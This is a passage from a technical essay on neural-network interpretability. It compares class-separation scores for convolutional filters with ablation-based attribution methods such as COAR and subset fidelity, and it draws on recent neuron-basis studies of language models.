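However, a neuron that people can interpret does not necessarily separate classes. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and cars have in common. Such a neuron cleanly detects a single feature, but it is a poor guide to whether an image shows a cat or a car, and a separation score for those two classes would rank it low. Cleaner neurons make filters more attractive as units of explanation, but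 they don't imply that predictions depend mostly on the class-separating ones.

The other evidence comes from language models, where a neuron outputs one number for each token (a word or part of a word). Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a neuron's positive and negative outputs count as separate poles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those learned by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split a model's activity into interpretable parts. This removes one of the main reasons to prefer learned directions to neurons.

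In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the specialised layers of another Qwen model, choosing them afresh each time the model ran. The loss rose by only 2.9%. As with the bed filter, a unit can be unimportant for most inputs but important for a few. A neuron that is weak for one token may be among the strongest for the next, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons can be removed.

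Each prediction can still depend on many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of these neurons rose about twentyfold.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model added the name "John" whether the text called for the Gospel writer or for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automatic description of the inputs that activated this neuron did not mention John. They also found that making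 a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

In image classifiers too, a separation score measures only what makes a filter respond, not how the filter affects the prediction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. A unit can strongly influence the output without being the best detector, and a test that scores only detection would undervalue it.

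These language-model results apply only partly to image classifiers. A convolutional filter produces a map instead of one number, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens instead of ten classes, so "separating the classes" has no simple equivalent there. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the new results. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. In the toy network with filters b + c and b − c, how much combinations matter determines whether scoring filters one at a time can find what the predictions depend on.

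## Can separation scores explain why a network made a prediction?

A separation score does not show that a filter caused a prediction, because it is calculated from the filter's outputs and the images' true labels, not from the network's predictions. Suppose a network predicts "cat" for a photograph, and one of its filters separates cats from everything else. If someone replaced every later layer with random weights, the filter's score would stay the same, although the network could no longer recognise anything. Murti and Bhattacharyya still infer a filter's role in predictions from separation when they write that discriminative filters can identify which filters contribute to predictions for a class.

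The conclusion needs three more facts about the network. One is that later layers use the filter's output as evidence for "cat". A high score doesn't ensure this. The filter that outputs 5.01 for cats and 5.00 for other images has a TV of 1, but the next layer would need a weight of 100 to turn that gap into a difference of 1. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar problem with directions that combine many units. The direction that best separates two groups rotates toward the directions with the least noise, and the network's activity may barely vary along it.

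To explain a single prediction, the filter's output for that image must also have favoured "cat", but a separation score describes a whole class. Suppose the filter responds strongly to 900 of 1,000 cat images, and the network recognises 940. The filter responded only weakly to at least 40 of the cats the network recognised, so something else must have identified them. We could instead take the output for a single image and calculate how much more likely that output is for a cat image than for another image. For the earlier cat filter, an output above 25 is nine times as likely. But that ratio measures what an observer could infer from the output, and the network may not use the output at all.

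Finally, no other filter should be able to replace this one. If one can, the network would have predicted "cat" even without this filter, so the prediction didn't depend on it, though the filter may still have contributed.

### Two identical filters

Filters a and b both output 1 for every cat and 0 for everything else. Both have a TV of 1, and any other separation score computed from their outputs will also be the same for both. The table shows the cat score for a cat image in three networks that use the filters differently. Each network predicts "cat" when its cat score is positive.

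| Cat score | All filters | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| a + b − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 − max(0, 1 − a − b) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the final layer assigns weight 1 to a and weight 0 to b, so every "cat" prediction depends on a, while b contributes nothing. A more accurate estimate of TV wouldn't distinguish them, because the difference between them is in the final layer.

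In the middle row, both filters have a weight of 1, and either is enough to produce the right answer. Ablating only one of them changes no predictions, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither filter matters. But the cat score falls by 1, so measuring scores would reveal the filter's contribution. In the bottom row, even the score stays the same until both filters are ablated.

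A similar effect in language models is called self-repair. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), later components adjust when an earlier one is missing, so ablation can understate how much the missing one mattered. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for such backups by ablating the main components and then measuring how much more the others mattered. Given one true backup and one other component, both picked at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. The test covered one model and one benchmark. The approach would also work in the toy network, because ablating b lowers the score by 1 once a is gone.

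### Estimating effects with COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a method that ablates many components at once. They called it COAR, for "component attribution via regression". It explains the prediction for one image as follows:

1. Choose a number that describes the prediction. Shah and colleagues use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the network is right.
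2. Pick a random 5% or 10% of the network's filters, set their weights to zero, and record the margin for the image.
3. Repeat this with tens of thousands of random subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of filters that were still in place.

The model has the form

margin ≈ b + Σ_i w_i k_i

where k_i is 1 if filter i was in place and 0 if it was ablated. The fitted w_i estimates how much filter i adds to the margin for this image. A filter that favours a wrong answer gets a negative w_i.

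The same method, applied to the cat score in the toy networks, gives filters a and b weights of 1 and 0 in the top row, and 1 and 1 in the middle row. In the bottom row, a matters only when b is missing, and vice versa. If each subset ablates 10% of the filters, each filter is missing 10% of the time, so both get a weight of 0.1. This is better than the zero that single ablations give, but a linear model still can't represent a backup properly. It predicts that losing both filters will lower the score by 0.2, but the score actually falls by 1.

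Shah and colleagues tested COAR by ablating new random subsets of each network's components and comparing the real margins with the predicted ones. They ablated 10% of the 2,306 filters at a time in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and 5% of the components at a time in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average correlation between real and predicted margins for COAR and four other methods.

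| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal influence | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Neuron conductance | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Gradient times parameter | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Ablating one component at a time | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| COAR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

COAR is clearly the best of the five. It accounts for 56% of the variation in margins for the ResNet-18 and 42% for the ResNet-50 (the squares of its correlations). Some of the remaining variation comes from interactions between filters. Some is probably estimation error, because Shah and colleagues used 100,000 subsets to estimate weights for the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, which is only about four subsets per weight.

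The single-ablation result is the most relevant to the discriminative filters hypothesis. Ablating one filter measures that filter's effect exactly, but the sum of these effects poorly predicts what happens when the ResNet-50 loses 1,136 filters together. A separation score is also computed for one filter at a time, so it doesn't show what a group of filters does either, and it doesn't measure any filter's effect.

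COAR is also limited, because it describes a network with some filters removed. When Shah and colleagues ablated 10% of the ResNet-50's filters instead of the 5% used for fitting, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48. The weights therefore depend partly on how many other filters are missing, and they may not be quite right for the intact network.

### Forgetting chain-link fences

To make the ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", Shah and colleagues computed COAR weights for some images of fences and some images of other things. For each filter, they compared the two groups of weights with a t-statistic:

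τ = (m_T − m_R) / √(v_T/n_T + v_R/n_R)

Here m is the mean, v is the variance and n is the number of images. T marks the fence images and R marks the others. They then ablated the eight filters with the highest τ, which reduced accuracy on fences from 66% to 20% and left accuracy on other classes about the same. They report that the method also works for other classes.

This formula is close to the separation scores, since τ² is n times the Fisher discriminant when both groups have n images. But Murti and Bhattacharyya compare a filter's outputs between fences and other images, while Shah and colleagues compare its effects. In the toy network with weights of 1 and 0, the outputs of b separate cats perfectly, but its effects are zero for every image.

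Murti and Bhattacharyya generally couldn't find class-specific filters in datasets with many classes. The fence result suggests that a network with 1,000 classes can still have a few filters that matter mostly to one class, and that one can find them by looking for class-specific effects instead of class-specific responses. The comparison is imperfect because the ResNet-50 is much wider than the ResNet56, the network on which DisCEdit-U worked least well.

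COAR can also explain mistakes on single images, which a separation score can't. The same network labelled one picture of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and ablating three filters corrected the label without changing the average margin on other images. Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set this way, one at a time, with overall accuracy falling by a median of at most 0.2%.

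### What to put in a filter's place

To measure a filter's effect on a prediction, we have to choose a value to replace its output. Suppose filter d outputs 0 for cats and 1 for everything else, and the cat score is 0.5 − d. If we set d to zero, nothing changes for cat images, so the filter seems irrelevant to "cat" predictions. If we instead replace its output with its average over the CIFAR-10 test set, which is 0.9, the cat score for those images falls to −0.4 and the network stops recognising cats. Both measurements are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes, and the second is closer to what people usually want to know.

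The choice of replacement also matters in real networks. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compared several replacements in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the constant that does the least damage caused 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the average. Much of the harm from zeroing a component therefore came from giving later layers unusual inputs, rather than from losing the component's information.

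Shah and colleagues make a similar point under the heading "Ablation is not removal". They mostly set components to zero because other researchers do, but they report that COAR also gave predictive weights when they scaled components down instead. An effect is more convincing when it appears with other replacements as well as zeros.

### Filters that detect the background

A filter can separate two kinds of bird without responding to birds. Suppose 95% of the photographs of waterbirds and 5% of the photographs of landbirds show water. A filter that detects water perfectly then has a TV of 0.9. The score is correct, since the filter's output is a good clue to the label in these photographs. But the score doesn't indicate whether the filter detects the bird or the water, or whether the network relies on the filter.

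If the network relies on the background, it will tend to misclassify landbirds in front of water. Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on it and got 87% accuracy overall but only 64% on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Using COAR weights from 20 training images of each combination, they found 210 filters whose removal raised the worst accuracy to 83% without lowering the average. If some of these filters respond to backgrounds, they could have high separation scores on the training images, and a pruning algorithm that used those scores would keep them.

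One simple way to investigate a suspicious filter is to score it again on images whose background is unrelated to the class. If half the waterbirds and half the landbirds appear in front of water, the TV of the water filter drops from 0.9 to 0. This shows what the filter detects but not whether the network uses it. To test that, one can change the background, keep the bird, and see whether the prediction changes. *H-SPLID* (Miklautz et al., 2025) measured how sensitive its classifiers were to changes in features such as the background, to check that they relied mainly on the relevant parts of the image.

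Conversely, a filter that hardly separates classes can still determine a prediction. Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a small blue square added to half of the aeroplane images. The network learned to treat the square as a sign of an aeroplane. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%, and ablating 25 filters brought accuracy back up to 84%.

A filter that detected only the blue square would give the same output for every ordinary test image, so its separation score would be zero for all ten classes. Yet adding the square to an image of a frog could cause that filter to make the network predict "aeroplane". Separation scores depend on the images used to compute them, and those may not include the images that matter most for an explanation.

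### Reconstructing a layer's output

Kashyap and colleagues took another approach with the subset fidelity score in ModHiFi. It concerns the sum that produces a filter's feature map,

Y = Σ_i A_i

where A_i is the contribution from incoming map i, after the filter's weights have been applied. The fidelity of a set C of contributions is

FS(C) = max_δ [1 − E‖Y − Σ_{i in C} δ_i A_i‖² / E‖Y‖²]

The numbers δ_i rescale the contributions to fit Y as closely as possible, and E is an average over images. A fidelity of 1 means the set can reproduce the sum exactly, and 0 means it can't reproduce any of it.

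For a single contribution, working out the best δ gives

FS(i) = (E⟨Y, A_i⟩)² / (E‖Y‖² · E‖A_i‖²)

where ⟨Y, A_i⟩ multiplies the two maps entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the square of a correlation, except that it doesn't subtract the means first. It includes the weights that the next layer applies, which separation scores leave out. In the toy network with weights of 1 and 0, fidelity to the cat score (ignoring the constant) is 1 for a and 0 for b, so it tells the identical filters apart.

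It can also go wrong. Suppose b has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0. Its contribution is now a hundredth of a's, but since δ can scale it up, its fidelity is also 1. Removing b would still change no predictions. If the contributions are uncorrelated, this can't happen, because the formula then reduces to each contribution's share of the total:

FS(i) = E‖A_i‖² / Σ_j E‖A_j‖²

Kashyap and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, picking the contributions with the highest individual scores gives the best possible set. They acknowledge that the assumption rarely holds exactly. When it fails, individual scores can miss contributions that matter only in combination. For example, the noise-cancelling filter from the pruning section would score 0, although it and its partner together have a fidelity of 1.

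Kashyap and colleagues also sampled 1,000 random sets of incoming maps at each size and kept the best. They report that fewer than 20% of a layer's incoming maps can typically reach a fidelity of 0.8 or more, although their appendix says this holds for at least half of the layers, and for fewer layers on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. When they compared trained networks with untrained ones, nearly all components of the untrained networks had very low fidelity, apart from a few with much higher scores. The pattern of fidelity scores therefore depends on training. The published plots of separation scores don't establish whether class separation does too.

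### From one layer to the prediction

A contribution can dominate one filter's output without affecting the prediction, since later layers may ignore that filter. Kashyap and colleagues therefore prove a bound that connects changes in a layer with changes in the network's final output:

E‖N − N′‖² ≤ K · Σ_c E‖Y_c − Y′_c‖²

N and N′ are the final outputs before and after a change to the layer, and Y_c and Y′_c are the outputs of the layer's filters. Each later layer can amplify a difference in its input by at most some factor, and the constant K is the product of these factors.

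The product of these factors grows quickly. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the worst-case constant spans up to 38 orders of magnitude, which is far too large to give a useful guarantee. When Kashyap and colleagues measured the ratio between the two errors for random changes, it was only 10 to 50. That is reassuring for pruning, although pruning algorithms don't make random changes.

The bound also works in only one direction. A change that barely affects the layer can't affect the prediction much, so contributions with little effect on the layer are safe to remove. But a change that affects the layer a lot may have no effect on the prediction. The bound therefore supports using fidelity to decide what to remove, but gives much less support to using it to explain predictions.

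The evidence that high-fidelity components matter to predictions comes from experiments that disturb them. In the earlier test on a ResNet-50, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a fifth of the high-fidelity components reduced accuracy far more than adding it to most of the others. Adding twice as much noise to half of each group reduced accuracy by 85 points for the high-fidelity components and 1.4 points for the others. The larger loss took accuracy from 95% to about 10%, which is no better than guessing.

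The difference is large, but the noise test may measure something slightly different from how much the network uses a filter. Their appendix describes adding noise to the weights. If they did that here, the size of the disturbance depends on how active the incoming map is, not on its original weight. In the toy network with weights of 1 and 0, adding 0.01 to either weight changes the cat score by the same amount, so the test can't distinguish the filter the network uses from the one it doesn't. Kashyap and colleagues' removal experiment doesn't have this problem, and it also showed a large gap, with the effect of random removal falling in between.

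### Why the same researchers changed scores

The three researchers who introduced the discriminative filters hypothesis in a 2023 paper also co-wrote ModHiFi, which doesn't score class separation. They say they wanted a method that needed no labels and also worked for vision transformers and language models, to which the older scores don't easily carry over. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they had given up on the hypothesis.

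Some of the old idea remains in the work of Kashyap and colleagues, who describe their unlearning method as removing the high-fidelity components "most discriminative for a specific target class", although the score itself doesn't compare classes. They also suggest trying TV distance in future work, but to measure how closely a set of components reproduces a layer's output, not how far apart the classes are.

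The evidence against the idea that separation makes a filter important comes from the unlearning comparison on ResNet-50, where the new score did slightly better. The change of score does not refute that idea.

### Three scores compared

None of the three scores needs gradients, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Separation score | COAR | Subset fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | needed | needed for the margin | not needed |
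| Passes through the network | 1,280 to score one class | 50,000 to 200,000 for each image explained | about 2,000 |
| What it explains | a class | a single image | a layer's output for any set of images |
| What it measures | association with the class | effect on the prediction | contribution to the next layer |

COAR samples a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, although Murti and Bhattacharyya call it exhaustive. It still takes far more computation than fidelity scores, which Kashyap and colleagues computed for a ResNet-50 in two to five minutes on one graphics card. Shah and colleagues found that COAR beat the other methods even with two to five times fewer samples.

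*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups component attribution methods by whether they use perturbations, gradients or linear approximations of the model. Separation scores don't fit any of these groups because they don't involve the network's output.

### Do separation scores predict ablation effects?

A direct test would compare the separation score of every filter in a network with the effect of ablating that filter. Morcos and colleagues did roughly this with mutual information and found no positive relationship with overall damage, while Zhou and colleagues found that selectivity does help to predict damage to individual classes. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for neurons in language models. It sorts each neuron's output into eight bins, measures how much knowing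 the bin reduces uncertainty about the label, and compares this with the effect of ablating the neuron. The paper notes that the two measures can disagree because the first doesn't use the model's predictions.

Other studies compare the effect of ablating a filter with the filter's activity instead of its separation score. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) ablated filters in an image classifier and measured how much the score of the predicted class fell. A filter's activity on an image had a correlation of only 0.07 with this drop. Multiplying the activity by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to the filter, raised the correlation to 0.92. According to the paper, this agreement partly follows from the method, since ablating one filter is much like computing a gradient. The study also tested only the ten filters per image that ranked highest on conductance, the measure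 it proposes. This selection may have lowered some of the correlations.

Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 in that test, which removed one filter at a time, but almost none in Shah and colleagues' experiments, which removed hundreds together. A score that predicts the effect of removing one filter can therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of removing many.

Some units respond reliably to a feature but have little influence on how the network uses it. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), neurons in a vision model tracked speckle, a grainy pattern in images, but restoring their activity didn't improve the model's reconstructions. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) picked features of an aircraft classifier that pointed to relevant parts of the image. Suppressing any one of them everywhere in the image never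 changed the predicted class. The paper concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and positions, in which case ablating a single feature is least informative.

In other cases, association and effect agree. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) studied networks that estimate treatment effects. It trained linear probes to predict a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and ranked neurons by their importance to the probes. Ablating the top-ranked neurons changed the networks' estimates the most, though the choice of neurons made less difference in earlier layers.

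The evidence is therefore mixed, and none of it uses Murti and Bhattacharyya's own score, η. A direct test would take little compute. A standard VGG16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, so ablating each one and classifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 million passes through a small network, which one modern graphics card could do within a few hours. A useful test would correlate η with the effect of ablation separately for each class and layer, because a single overall figure would mix early filters that matter for every class with late ones that matter for only a few.

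### Shortlist, then ablate

Separation scores take little compute, so they are a sensible way to choose which filters to test. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) used activity scores to find neurons in an audio model that were active mainly for particular classes, including 26 that classical music and jazz shared. Switching these neurons off affected the target classes more than switching off random neurons did. The evidence that the neurons mattered came from this ablation rather than from the activity scores.

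For an image classifier, the procedure could look like this:

1. Score the filters on one set of images and keep, say, the 50 that best separate cats from the rest.
2. On a different set of images, ablate the 50 together and then one at a time. Record the margins as well as the accuracy, for cats and for every other class.
3. Repeat with random sets that have the same number of filters in each layer.
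4. With the shortlisted filters still ablated, test the remaining ones for backups.
5. To explain one prediction, repeat the ablations on that image.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) compared each group of neurons it tested in audio-language models with 20 random sets. A group no different from the random sets would have a 1 in 21 chance of doing more damage than all 20. The study also drew sets that matched the real group in how often and how strongly the neurons were active. Without this control, a group of filters might look important for recognizing cats just because its filters are unusually active.

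Even a successful ablation may not identify the only explanation for a prediction. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) proposes testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons and looking for two effective sets with no neuron in common. If such sets exist, finding only one of them would give a correct but incomplete account of the prediction.

The shortlist will also miss some filters that matter. A noise-cancelling filter or a detector for a planted blue square could have a separation score of zero and still change predictions. That study guards against a similar problem by choosing six of its 12 neurons for their measured effects and six for their estimated effects, so that neurons with weak individual effects could be included. A shortlist of filters could likewise include some with low separation but a high value of gradient times activation, which takes only one extra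 backward pass per image to compute.
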